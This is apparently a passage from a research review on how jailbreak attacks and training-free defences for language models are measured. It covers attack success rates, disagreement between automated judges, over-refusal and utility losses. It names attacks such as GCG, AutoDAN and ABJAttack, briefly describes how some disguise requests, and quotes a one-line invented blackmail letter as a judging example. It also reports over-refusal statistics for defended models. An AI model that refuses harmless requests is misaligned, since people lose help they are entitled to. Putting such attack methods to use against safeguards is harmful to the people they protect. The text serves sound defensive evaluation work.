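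Budgets also affect what counts as a success. In single-trial testing, the attacker chooses one prompt and sends it once, and the judge scores one answer. In many-trial testing, the judge scores every attempt and the request counts as broken if any of them succeeds, so the rates are higher. The GCG rates in the table above are many-trial rates, judged at each of up to 250 steps, and aren't directly comparable with single-trial figures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about attacks and system safety rest on comparing unlike ASRs or on measurements with low validity. Comparing single-trial rates with many-trial rates is an easy way to make the first mistake.

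Many-trial testing also multiplies the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly marks a harmless answer as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent. By the same formula as for repeated answers, the chance of at least one false success over K attempts is

F = 1 − (1 − f)^K

With an error rate of 2% and 50 attempts, F = 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, so a defended model that never produced anything harmful would still have a measured ASR of about 64%.

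This also shrinks the measured gain. If attacks truly succeed on a share s of the requests, the measured ASR is s + (1 − s)F, since some of the remaining requests have a false success. Subtracting the defended rate from the undefended one gives

measured gain = true gain × (1 − F)

as long as F is the same in both runs. A true gain of 50 points would appear as 49 points with one attempt per request and as 18 points with 50. The defence would look weak because the tester gave the judge more chances to be wrong.

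Real errors are probably not independent. A judge that misreads one answer is likely to misread similar answers to the same request, which makes F smaller. Beyer and colleagues' results also suggest this. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 2%, 250 attempts would produce a false success on more than 99% of requests, yet their lowest ASR was 47%. Their judge either made errors much less often than that or made them mainly on certain requests. They recommend allowing for the judge's false positives and checking apparent successes by hand. In the example with 50 attempts on each of 100 requests, that would mean finding about 100 false successes among 5,000 answers, which is tedious but feasible.

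Many-trial rates may overstate what an attacker could do on a monitored service. The provider may notice someone sending hundreds of near-identical harmful requests and block the account, and most tests leave this out. The rates are more realistic for an open model that the attacker can run privately, although such an attacker could also switch off most training-free defences.

### Averages and worst cases

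Attackers can look for the method that works instead of picking one at random. Worst-case attack success rate (ASR), the highest rate for any attack in the test, is therefore a better measure of the threat they pose than an average over several attacks. Against undefended Claude Sonnet 4, Hong and colleagues' 16 attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average, but the best succeeded 68% of the time.

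The average and worst-case success rates can give quite different gains for the same defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the Llama 2 system prompt lowered the average success rate of Si and colleagues' two attacks from 64.5% to 29%, a gain of 35.5 points. The worst-case rate fell only from 71% to 52.5%, a gain of 18.5 points, because AutoDAN still worked more than half the time. Goal prioritization gained about 60 points by the average and 65.5 by the worst case, so its lead over the system prompt almost doubles when the attacker can choose between the attacks.

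RPO's average gain was slightly negative in Hong and colleagues' test, but its results varied widely between attacks. The defence gained 36.2 points against each of two attacks, one of them GPTFuzzer, and lost between 14.6 and 25.5 points against four others, including GCG. An operator who expected only GPTFuzzer might reasonably install RPO, but an attacker who knew it was installed would use a different attack.

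Attackers can also try several methods on a request until one works. The ABJAttack experiment suggests how much this can help. The best of its four helper models produced a successful attack on 61 of the 100 requests, but at least one of the four succeeded on 88. Even the worst-case ASR for a single method can therefore underestimate the success rate of an attacker with several methods and enough time.

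Worst-case figures are more affected by chance than averages, because the highest measured rate tends to come from an attack that did well by chance. Suppose 20 attacks all have a true ASR of 10%, and a tester tries each on a separate set of 100 requests. The highest measured rate would typically be about 16%. Repeating the strongest attack on new requests would correct for this. Adding an attack can also raise the worst case but never lower it, so a worst-case rate over 20 attacks is not comparable with one over two. A team that tests its defence more thoroughly will therefore tend to report a worse figure.

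## Who decides whether an attack succeeded?

The judges used to measure attack success rate (ASR) apply different criteria. Some check whether the model refused, some whether the output is harmful, and others whether it would help someone do harm. A defence can change the result on one criterion without changing the others, so its measured gain depends on the judge.

### What each kind of judge measures

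The simplest judge searches the output for phrases typical of a refusal and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. Rando and colleagues call this early method a crude proxy for harm. In Hong and colleagues' version, an output counts as safe if it contains any phrase on a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "illegal" and "is not". A harmful answer that says a door "is not" locked therefore counts as safe. The method can also count a harmless answer as a successful attack. In one of their cases, a model misread a disguised request about bullying and gave advice on supporting children, which the search recorded as a success because it contained none of the listed phrases.

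Trained classifiers learn from outputs that people have labelled. The HarmBench classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B, receives a description of the harmful behaviour along with the output and answers yes or no. Its instructions require a clear and more than minimal instance of the behaviour. Discussing the subject doesn't count, and if the request is for malicious code, the output must contain actual code. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) describes the classifier's validation set as 596 pairs of requests and outputs. Three people labelled each pair, and the label was decided by majority vote.

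StrongREJECT, a graded rubric from 2024, also measures how useful the output would be. A language model decides whether the output is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a refusal always gets 0. There is also a small model trained to predict the score directly. To get an ASR from these scores, a tester has to choose a cut-off, such as the 0.5 in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Averaging the scores instead hides a distinction, because an average of 0.4 could mean 40 excellent harmful answers and 60 refusals, or 100 vague answers.

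Testers can also write their own judging instructions for a general-purpose language model. Hong and colleagues give their main judge, GPT-4.1-mini, only the output and have it check for potentially harmful content. *D-Judge* (2026) reprints a prompt with four levels: refusal, vacuous, partial success and full success. Counting partial successes raises the reported ASR. *SAID* (2025), which proposes a defence, uses a GPT-based judge to decide whether the assistant managed to "refuse, redirect, or defend against" the request, so changing the subject counts as a success for the defence.

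People can weigh context that a rule misses, but they are slow and also make mistakes. Rando and colleagues note that non-experts have trouble telling whether instructions for building a bomb would produce a useful design.

These judges can disagree about the same output. In an invented example, a model is asked for a blackmail letter and writes, "I'm sorry it has come to this, but I have the photographs. Pay me by Friday or your employer will see them." The verdicts below are illustrative.

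| Judge | What it looks for | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | A refusal phrase | Failed, because of "I'm sorry" |
| HarmBench classifier | A clear instance of the requested behaviour | Succeeded |
| StrongREJECT, cut-off 0.5 | A specific and convincing answer | Failed, with ratings of 2 and 3 and a score of 0.375 |
| Language model shown only the output | Potentially harmful content | Succeeded |
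| Person asked whether the model complied | Compliance | Succeeded |

Phrase matching is wrong here. StrongREJECT's verdict is easier to defend, because the letter is short and generic and would be little help to a blackmailer.

### The same outputs, judged again

Even a single judge can give very different results depending on what the tester shows it. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same 397 saved outputs from Qwen3-8B under ABJAttack, which disguises a request as a description of a person for the model to analyse. They gave the classifier the original harmful request as the description of the behaviour in one run and the full attack prompt in the other.

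| Helper model that wrote the attack | ASR, judge shown attack prompt | ASR, judge shown original request | Difference | ASR, GPT-4.1-mini shown only the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.8% | 6.2% | 86.6 points | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 10.0% | 84.0 points | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.0% | 3.0% | 80.0 points | 27.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89.0% | 18.0% | 71.0 points | 61.0% |

Hong and colleagues' examples suggest that the classifier makes mistakes whether it sees the attack prompt or only the original request. In one case, the attack prompt described a suspicious character connected with misinformation, and the model wrote a general analysis of the character without doing what the original request asked. The classifier marked this as harmful when it saw the attack prompt, probably because the prompt looked sinister. In another case, the original request concerned breaking into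 a network. The model analysed the disguised version and described a technically dangerous scheme, but the classifier marked the output as safe when it saw only the original request.

Xu and colleagues compare the output with the original request. This makes sense when an attack changes only the wording, but it can miss harm when the model answers a transformed task. Depending on the helper, GPT-4.1-mini rated between 25% and 46% of the outputs harmful when the classifier, given the original request, rated them safe. Showing the judge only the output avoids both problems, but the judge then can't assess whether the text answers the request, and "potentially harmful" is a low threshold. Hong and colleagues have not yet compared any of these verdicts with human labels, so their experiment shows how much the judges disagree but not which is most accurate.

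The choice of judge input matters even more when testing a defence. If the tester gives the judge the whole prompt, the defended run's prompt includes the text added by Self-Reminder or RPO, so the verdict could differ from the undefended run's even if the attacked model's output doesn't.

RPO's gain, which was negative under Hong and colleagues' main judge and positive under phrase matching, was close to zero under the HarmBench classifier:

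| Judge | RPO's gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, shown only the output | −3.2 points | −4.3 to −2.1 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.8 points | −0.7 to 2.3 |
| Phrase matching | +2.0 points | 0.7 to 3.5 |

Phrase matching measures something very close to what RPO's search optimised. According to GPT-4.1-mini, the string turned 17.7% of outputs from safe to harmful and only about 14.5% from harmful to safe. Testing more prompts would not resolve the conflict, because the first and last intervals are already far apart. However, all three results show that RPO's average effect in this test was small.

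Beyer and colleagues looked for similar disagreements on a much larger scale, running ten attacks on 25 models with 300 HarmBench requests. They gave all 5,269,564 outputs to two judges, the HarmBench classifier and the small StrongREJECT model. ASRs were consistently lower with StrongREJECT, as its stricter definition would suggest. The gap reached 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models. These rates are based on many attempts per request, over which errors accumulate, so the gaps might be smaller with one answer per request.

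The gap varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B. If different versions of the same model can affect the judges differently, so can the same model with and without a defence. This matters because subtracting the ASR with the defence from the ASR without it cancels the gap only if the gap is the same in both.

Beyer and colleagues also describe a case where the judge probably changed a conclusion. An earlier study compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on StrongREJECT's 313 requests. According to the automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of the attacks and Claude 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of about 0.004. When people checked the outputs, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the p-value rose to about 0.38. The judge had counted too many attacks as successful for both models, but more for Claude.

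Judges sometimes agree more closely. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate business software, used a Claude Haiku model as its judge and had GPT-5.4 rescore 178 of the attempts. Their verdicts on whether harm occurred matched in 92.1% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84. Haiku's verdicts give an ASR of 51.7% and GPT-5.4's give 56.2%. An agent's actions may be easier to judge than its prose, since a record of the attempt shows whether it sent a file or changed a setting.

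### Comparing judges with people

Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so some studies check their verdicts against human labels. The largest such audit here is *A Coin Flip for Safety*, whose corresponding author also worked on Beyer and colleagues' study. It ran five attacks on four open models, from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, using 100 HarmBench requests. People labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT scored above 0.5.

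The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people through a labelling company to label another 4,272. The hired labellers first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and a review of 90 assignments found 95% agreement on whether an output was harmful. Everyone saw the original request and rated the output from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They ignored whether the instructions would work, so broken malicious code could still count as harmful.

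StrongREJECT had flagged all 6,642 outputs, but only 1,437 (22%) were harmful by this standard, so people disagreed with its labels almost four times out of five. The paper mistakenly gives 22% as the share of harmless outputs. The disagreement rate isn't StrongREJECT's general error rate, because it depends on how many outputs the researchers took from each attack and model.

The paper then tested four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset of 2,746 outputs. Half were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. The paper gives the average accuracy across judges as 57% in one place and 53% in another.

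These numbers are worse than they would be in an ordinary test, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. If 80 of 100 outputs are plain refusals, and a judge gets all of those and 11 of the other 20 right, its overall accuracy is 91%. The ASR could still be inaccurate, because it depends mostly on those 20 difficult outputs.

Combining judges did not solve the problem. For several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings either. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) averages the scores of four judges. Averaging may reduce random errors, but it can't remove a mistake that all four judges make.

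*A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying each attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision, the share of its "harmful" verdicts that people confirm. If a judge reports an ASR of 60% and people confirm half of the successes they check, the corrected ASR is 30%. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N, an attack that samples answers to many slightly altered copies of a request, from the highest ASR to the lowest. The correction doesn't add back harmful outputs that the judge missed. To correct a defence's gain, a tester would also need to measure precision separately with and without the defence. The paper didn't do this because it tested no defences.

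### Why defences make judging harder

A judge's errors affect a defence's gain in a predictable way as long as the error rates stay the same. Let s be the share of outputs that are truly harmful, h the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and e the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then

measured ASR = h·s + e·(1 − s)

and, if h and e are the same with and without the defence,

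measured gain = (h − e) × true gain

With h = 0.88 and e = 0.22, a true gain of 50 points would appear as 33. Every defence would look weaker than it is, but their order would not change. The comparison becomes unreliable when a defence itself changes h or e.

A change of style alone can change a judge's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 labelled outputs, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news and as stories. People labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' original labels, and their labels matched those of the original outputs at least 99% of the time. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful outputs in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Its rate of wrongly flagging harmless outputs fell from 22% to 14%.

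These rates mean that the classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original outputs but only 39 of the stories. A defence that turned every answer into a story would therefore show a 16-point gain on this set without making any answer safer. WildGuard, another trained classifier, missed 2% of the harmful originals and 12% of the stories. Bullet points had little effect on any of the four judges tested, and stories had fairly little effect on Llama Guard 3. The set is small, and no defence produced these changes in style, so the 16 points show that such a gain is possible but do not estimate its size for any real method.

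Many training-free defences change how outputs look. Strong steering can garble the text, and goal prioritization and SAGE may lead the model to write a long safety analysis before the answer. If the tester cuts outputs off at a fixed length, that analysis could push the harmful part past the limit, and the judge would never see it. Beyer and colleagues point out that output length affects the ASR and that papers don't share a standard length. They recommend judging the full response. They also cite work in which judges produced more false alarms on models protected by circuit breakers, a trained defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. These false alarms make a defence look worse than it is.

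A defence that resembles the judge creates a different problem. Rando and colleagues warn that an output filter similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs as the judge. Hong and colleagues' output filter is an extreme case because it uses the same phrase search as one of their judges. It blocks any answer without a refusal phrase, so its ASR under that judge would be about zero whatever the model wrote.

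The main results for the filter use GPT-4.1-mini to judge success, which avoids this circularity. On the hosted models, 2.7% of attacks still succeeded. These outputs presumably contained both a refusal phrase, which let them through the filter, and material that GPT-4.1-mini classified as harmful. Tests of two-pass self-checking would be circular in the same way if one language model both checked the drafts and scored the final answers.

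A judge's instructions can also connect it to the defence. *Training with Honeypots* studies a trained defence and uses one judge whose prompt tells it to classify "honeypots", the defence's decoy answers, as non-actionable. This is reasonable if the decoys are useless to an attacker, since a judge might otherwise mistake them for harmful advice. But a judge with that instruction is poorly suited to finding a decoy that contains something useful. The paper also reports results from judges without the instruction, so readers can see how much it matters.

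### The case of SAGE on Mistral

Si and colleagues' results for SAGE show how hard phrase matching can be to interpret. Judged by a search for refusal phrases, Mistral-7B with SAGE refused every HarmBench request and every XSTest prompt, which suggests an extremely cautious model. Yet by the same measure, AutoDAN succeeded against it 100% of the time, compared with 76% without the defence.

The perfect HarmBench result is weak evidence that SAGE helped Mistral recognise harm, because XSTest consists largely of safe requests and the model apparently refused those too. It may have refused everything, or it may have written a safety analysis that included a phrase on the list, whatever it wrote next.

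With SAGE, none of the 200 AutoDAN outputs contained a listed phrase, compared with 48 without it. This doesn't show that any of those 48 became harmful. AutoDAN's long prompts may have overridden SAGE's instructions and made the model comply, which would be a serious backfire. But the model could also have declined in words that weren't on the list, stopped after analysing the request, or produced nonsense. The jump from refusing everything to refusing nothing makes a change of format plausible, but doesn't rule out real compliance. SAGE's good result against AutoDAN on Llama-3.1-8B needs the same check, since an output can contain a listed phrase and still include the harmful content.

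Reading the 48 outputs that changed would probably settle the question for Mistral. Until someone does, the 24-point increase is evidence about the wording of the outputs and doesn't prove that SAGE makes Mistral more dangerous.

### Checking the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers report results from several popular judges, publish the exact judge setup, and check about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defence. Using several judges adds relatively little computation, because judging takes much less than running the attacks. If a defence has a similar gain under judges that work in different ways, the result is less likely to depend on one judge's quirks. The hand check is still needed because judges can share the same mistakes.

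The published setup should include the judge's input. The label "HarmBench classifier" would describe both sets of results in the ABJAttack experiment, even though they differ by up to 87 points. Publishing the attacked models' outputs is even more useful, because other researchers can then apply a new judge without repeating the attacks. Hong and colleagues have released their outputs.

Checking 100 outputs by hand can show that a judge is often wrong, but it can't measure the error rate to within a few points. If the judge is wrong on 10 of the 100, the 95% interval for its error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. Testing a defence means splitting the sample between the runs with and without it. With 50 outputs from each run and five errors in each, both intervals would run from about 4% to 21%. That could reveal a judge that fails badly on defended outputs, but it couldn't settle a dispute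 over a few points, as with RPO. Testers could learn more from the same number of checks by focusing on outputs where the judges disagree or where adding the defence changed the verdict. They would still need a random sample of the rest to find errors that the judges share.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes choosing requests that are easier to judge. Keeping only the 41 requests on which its judges were most accurate raised their average accuracy to 70%. This makes the measurements more reliable but narrows what they cover, because subtle harms such as propaganda may be the hardest to judge. A defence that works well on the remaining requests might do badly on those removed.

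Beyer and colleagues also give reasons to accept imperfect judges. Language is ambiguous, no set of rules will cover every case, and automated judges are, in their words, "the only practical and scalable approach available". Reading Hong and colleagues' 166,200 outputs at one a minute would take 2,770 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Beyer and colleagues add that image generation advanced rapidly even though people criticised its standard measures for disagreeing with human perception.

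This is a good argument for using automated judges on most outputs, but a less convincing one for skipping the hand check, which would take under two hours at the same pace. The comparison with image generation also applies better to large improvements than to small ones. A rough measure can show a field's progress over several years and still be too rough to rank two defences whose gains differ by five points.

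## What does a defence do to harmless requests and running costs?

A defence that replaced every answer with "I can't help with that" would reduce the attack success rate (ASR) to zero on any model, but it would also make the model useless. Testers can't tell from the ASR alone whether a defence recognises attacks or refuses everything, so they need to send harmless requests too. They also need to measure the defence's running costs.

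### A defence as a classifier

Panda, Nizar and Wick (2024), in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, compare defences in much the same way as binary classifiers. A defended model in effect sorts requests into those it answers and those it refuses, so it can make two kinds of mistake. It can answer a harmful request, which raises the ASR, or refuse a harmless one, which is over-refusal. Suppose it refuses a share H of harmful requests and a share B of harmless ones. A simple measure of how well it tells them apart is

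discrimination = H − B

A model that refuses everything has H = B = 1 and scores zero. A model that answers everything also scores zero, as does one that decides by tossing a coin.

Panda and colleagues tested a defence that prompts the original model, or a second one, to improve the response. On Llama 2, it cut the success rate of GCG, an attack that appends optimised strings, from 46% to 0%, with little loss in instruction-following. They also ran prominent existing defences on standard over-refusal benchmarks, which consist of harmless prompts that look dangerous, and found refusal rates as high as 100%. A model that refuses all of these prompts might still answer ordinary requests.

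The difference H − B gives both mistakes equal weight, which rarely suits a real service. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a defence raises refusals by 50 percentage points on harmful requests and by 5 points on harmless ones. It then refuses 50 more harmful requests and 4,995 more harmless ones. That might be acceptable if the harmful requests concerned biological weapons, but probably not if they were for rude poems.

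### Refusing more, or telling requests apart

A defence can lower ASR by making a model more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, call this a safety shift. They call a widening gap between the model's treatment of harmful and harmless requests harmfulness discrimination. They measure the shift as the change in the average probability of refusal, calculated separately for each group, and discrimination as the change in the distance between the two groups' distributions. If a defence raises the average probability from 0.4 to 0.7 on harmful requests and from 0.1 to 0.4 on harmless ones, both groups have shifted by 0.3 and the gap between the averages is unchanged.

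Long and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images as well as text. They asked it whether it would comply with or refuse each request, and recorded the probability it gave each option. Safety reminders and fine-tuning mostly made the model more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones. Rewriting the request, for instance by first having the model describe the image or state the user's intention, mostly helped it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding random noise had little effect. The same patterns appeared in the text-only Llama-3.1-8B.

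Their results for actual answers fit these labels less well. The table gives figures for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, with harmful ones for contrast. The last column averages the two before it, so a model that refused everything would score 50%.

| Defence | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
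| None | 30% | 96% | 63% |
| Reminder to be responsible | 47% | 92% | 70% |
| Worked examples | 52% | 92% | 72% |
| Describe the image first | 27% | 94% | 60% |
| State the intention first | 26% | 97% | 61% |

Worked examples belong to the family of defences that supposedly just shifts refusals, yet they raised refusals by 22 points on harmful requests and only 4 on harmless ones. The choice of examples may have helped, because three of the six showed the model answering a harmless request. Both rewriting methods made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. A model's prediction of whether it would refuse is evidently an imperfect guide to what it does, since the rank correlation across defences between success rates in the two settings was only 0.59.

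One combined defence comes close to refusing everything. Long and colleagues had the smaller LLaVA describe the image, then removed the image from the final request and added the reminder. Refusals of harmful MOSSBench requests rose from 14% to 93%, but the share of harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97% to 16%. The average of the two rates stayed at about 55%, so the defence made the model no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

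Explaining why a model refuses a harmless request requires examining its internal activations. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations for clearly harmful and clearly safe prompts, then applies it to harmless prompts that the model refuses. If the probe labels them harmful, the model's internal representation probably doesn't distinguish them from harmful prompts. If the probe labels them safe, the refusal probably arises at a later step, and a defence might remove it without weakening the model's ability to recognise harm.

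Making a model safer may not require a fixed loss of usefulness. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) suggests that rewriting prompts to improve harmless tasks could also make jailbreaks easier to reject, and uses reinforcement learning to train a prompt rewriter for both aims. That method requires training, but the suggestion applies equally to handwritten prompts.

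### What a reminder costs on seven models

Self-Reminder is one of the simplest defences, and Mai, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured its benefits and drawbacks on seven models in *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*. They measured over-refusal with 500 prompts such as "how to kill a mosquito". The ASRs below are averages of their results for six attacks on AdvBench requests.

| Model | ASR without and with Self-Reminder | Defence gain | False refusals without and with | Rise in false refusals |
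|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 72% to 62% | 10.5 points | 5% to 10% | 5 points |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 66% to 47% | 19.7 points | 7% to 22% | 15 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 56% to 36% | 20.5 points | 11% to 38% | 27 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 7% to 2% | 4.8 points | 46% to 76% | 30 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% to 0.5% | 1.5 points | 19% to 76% | 57 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49% to 16% | 33.5 points | 8% to 38% | 30 points |
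| GPT-4 Turbo | 34% to 11% | 22.3 points | 9% to 22% | 13 points |

The reminder caused the most over-refusal in the model with the least to gain from it. Llama 3 already resisted 98% of these attacks, and with the reminder it wrongly refused three quarters of the harmless prompts. The trade-off was much better for GPT-4, whose resistance rose by 22 points while its over-refusal rose by 13.

Self-Reminder raised false refusals much more on Llama-3-8B than on Mistral-7B v0.2. This complicates the view of Xu and colleagues that the defence works better on Llama because Llama has stronger safety training. The reminder may well draw on that training, but part of its effect seems to come from a general readiness to refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Xu and colleagues also report that Self-Reminder barely affected accuracy on maths and logic problems, but few of those problems sound dangerous,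 so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

Two choices by Mai and colleagues make the false-refusal rates look worse. Half of their 500 prompts come from a group labelled "controversial", and a developer might want the model to decline some of these. They also count an answer that apologises and then helps as a refusal when the request is harmless but as compliance when it is harmful, so a defence that only added an apology to each answer would raise the false-refusal rate and get no credit for safety.

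An ordinary system prompt can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. In Si and colleagues' tests, the default Llama 2 prompt lowered GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 39.5% to 29%, but raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 40% to 91%. On Llama-3.1-8B, it stopped most of the GCG attacks and raised those refusals only from 5% to 10%. The prompt's effect on harmless requests in one model is thus a poor guide to its effect in another, even within the same family.

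### Gain against usefulness

Hong and colleagues measured other kinds of damage as well as refusals. They sent each defended model 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and TruthfulQA, and 100 prompts each from FollowBench and IFEval, two open-ended tests that check whether an answer meets stated requirements, such as a format or length. They used a Qwen3-8B judge to count refusals.

The output filter had the largest gain on the six hosted models, 23.8 points, but it lowered the FollowBench score by 71.5 points. Hong and colleagues attribute this drop to the filter's design. The filter flags answers by matching phrases and replaces the flagged answers with a fixed refusal.

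Back-translation lowered the FollowBench score by 51.9 points and the IFEval score by 60.0, but raised refusals by only 2.6. Measuring only over-refusal would therefore have made the defence look almost harmless. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 89.2% to about 11%, which is worse than guessing among four options, so the model can't have been answering many of the questions as asked. Perhaps the prompt that the defence reconstructs from the model's response leaves out the answer options and formatting instructions.

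The next table covers all nine defences on the five open models. Every figure is a change in percentage points. The output filter's gain is the difference between the printed attack success rates.

| Defence | Defence gain | Multiple choice | FollowBench | IFEval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 35.4 | −34.0 | −56.7 | −32.5 | +28.8 |
| PrimeGuard | 31.0 | −4.0 | −11.7 | −9.9 | +2.3 |
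| Input filter | 30.5 | −55.2 | −73.1 | −45.6 | +36.1 |
| Back-translation | 27.7 | −58.7 | −47.6 | −39.2 | +4.2 |
| JailGuard | 20.3 | −11.0 | −21.0 | −19.2 | +34.4 |
| SmoothLLM | 7.2 | +1.4 | −13.0 | −13.9 | +3.1 |
| Perplexity filter | 2.7 | −0.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| GradSafe | 1.3 | −3.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| RPO | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −7.2 | +2.8 |

A chart can plot each defence's gain on the horizontal axis and its change in FollowBench score on the vertical axis, with the best results at the top right. One defence dominates another if it has both a larger gain and a smaller loss in FollowBench score. The defences that no other dominates form the frontier.

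The plot shows four defences. GradSafe and the perplexity filter are at the top left, with almost no damage and almost no gain. PrimeGuard, which assesses a request's risk and handles it accordingly, is far to the right and only a little lower. The output filter is slightly further right but much lower. It gains 4.4 points more than PrimeGuard but loses another 45 points on FollowBench, a trade-off few operators would accept.

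PrimeGuard dominates the input filter, back-translation, JailGuard and SmoothLLM. RPO has a negative gain under the main judge, so having no defence dominates it.

The frontier changes with the choice of harmless test. With multiple-choice accuracy on the vertical axis, SmoothLLM joins the frontier because its score rose by 1.4 points, and both the perplexity filter and GradSafe drop off. With IFEval, only GradSafe drops off. Some of these changes depend on differences of a point or less, which mean very little with 100 prompts. The contrast between SmoothLLM's multiple-choice and open-ended results is much larger. When a tenth of the characters are scrambled, a model can probably still pick the right letter but fail to follow an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs.

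A rise in refusals can also overstate the loss of usefulness. JailGuard raised refusals by 34.4 points, but the FollowBench score fell by only 21.0. The judge may have counted some partial answers as refusals, and a refusal can meet some requirements, such as a length limit, by accident.

### When two utility tests disagree

The measured effect of SAGE, the defence that prompts a model to judge a request's safety before answering, depends heavily on the test. In Si and colleagues' study, it raised Mistral-7B's score on MT-Bench, where another language model grades open-ended answers out of ten, from 8.2 to 9.1, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 0.56 to 0.26. Someone who reported only one of these tests could conclude either that SAGE makes the model more useful or that it wipes out the model's knowledge. Both Llama 3.1 models also scored higher on MT-Bench and lower on MMLU with SAGE.

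Neither conclusion is reliable. Si and colleagues' MMLU template ends with "A:", where a scorer would expect the answer, but SAGE makes the model write an assessment first. An accuracy close to the 0.25 expected from guessing suggests that the scorer stopped detecting the model's answers. Five combinations of model and input-level method in the main results have an MMLU accuracy of exactly 0.220, which could happen if the scorer chose the same option for every question. The MT-Bench score may be higher only because the grader favours answers that begin with careful reasoning.

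Mistral with SAGE probably did not refuse everything, though its perfect refusal rates under phrase matching might suggest it did. A model that refused everything could hardly score 9.1 on the ordinary tasks in MT-Bench.

Internal methods produced the opposite disagreement. Steering Mistral with the sycophancy vector cut its MT-Bench score from 8.2 to 1.7 but left its MMLU accuracy unchanged at 0.556. The bias version of spectral editing raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama's MMLU accuracy from 0.64 to 0.72 but cut its MT-Bench score from 9.0 to 1.8. Choosing an MMLU option takes a single step, while writing an MT-Bench answer takes hundreds, so an edit that slightly disturbs each step could ruin the text without affecting the choice.

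A model's score can also be too low without a defence for a test to reveal any damage. Llama-2-7B had an MMLU accuracy of 0.24 with no defence, about what random guessing gives with four options. The methods that Si and colleagues added left it between 0.22 and 0.26. These scores are not evidence that the methods preserve the model's knowledge, because the undefended model showed no such knowledge on this test. On Llama 2, only the open-ended scores can show a loss, and they fell with every input-level method.

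Mai and colleagues' accuracy test measures both knowledge and format-following. They adapted 570 MMLU questions to look more like ordinary use, told the model how to present its answer, and marked answers in any other format as wrong. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 0.31 to 0.03 with in-context defence, which puts examples of refusals before the request. When they read the responses to the over-refusal prompts, they found that Llama 2 was often refusing the harmful request in the defence's example instead of responding to the prompt itself.

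Yet GPT-4's accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.82 with the same defence, and also with Self-Reminder. Mai and colleagues think the added text encouraged longer reasoning, since GPT-4's reasoning was 34% longer on average with prompt-modifying defences. A rise of five points is close to the margin of error for two separate samples of 570 questions, so the improvement may be partly luck.

### Safe answers that turn harmful

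A defence can backfire by turning safe outputs harmful, which neither a utility test nor an average ASR will show. In Hong and colleagues' tests, RPO did this to 17.7% of outputs under attack and 19.5% of outputs for plain harmful requests with no attack. The undefended open models answered about 64% of those plain requests safely, so RPO turned roughly three in ten of the safe answers harmful. These figures come from the main judge, and RPO's overall gain depends on which judge is used.

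On the open models, SmoothLLM also backfired more often on plain requests (11.3%) than on attacks (9.1%). This matters because an unskilled user would send plain requests. Scrambling the characters may hide the words that would have led the model to refuse.

Some apparent backfire is noise. An output filter that can only pass an answer or replace it with a fixed refusal can't make a safe answer harmful, yet Hong and colleagues recorded backfire of about 1% for theirs. Rerunning an attack can produce a different prompt, and hosted models can vary between runs, so it is reasonable to treat rates up to about 1% as noise. By that standard, RPO and SmoothLLM clearly backfire. GradSafe's rate of 6.6% on plain requests is puzzling, because a detector that only screens requests shouldn't change the answers to those it lets through. One possible cause is that the software runs the model differently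 with and without the detector.

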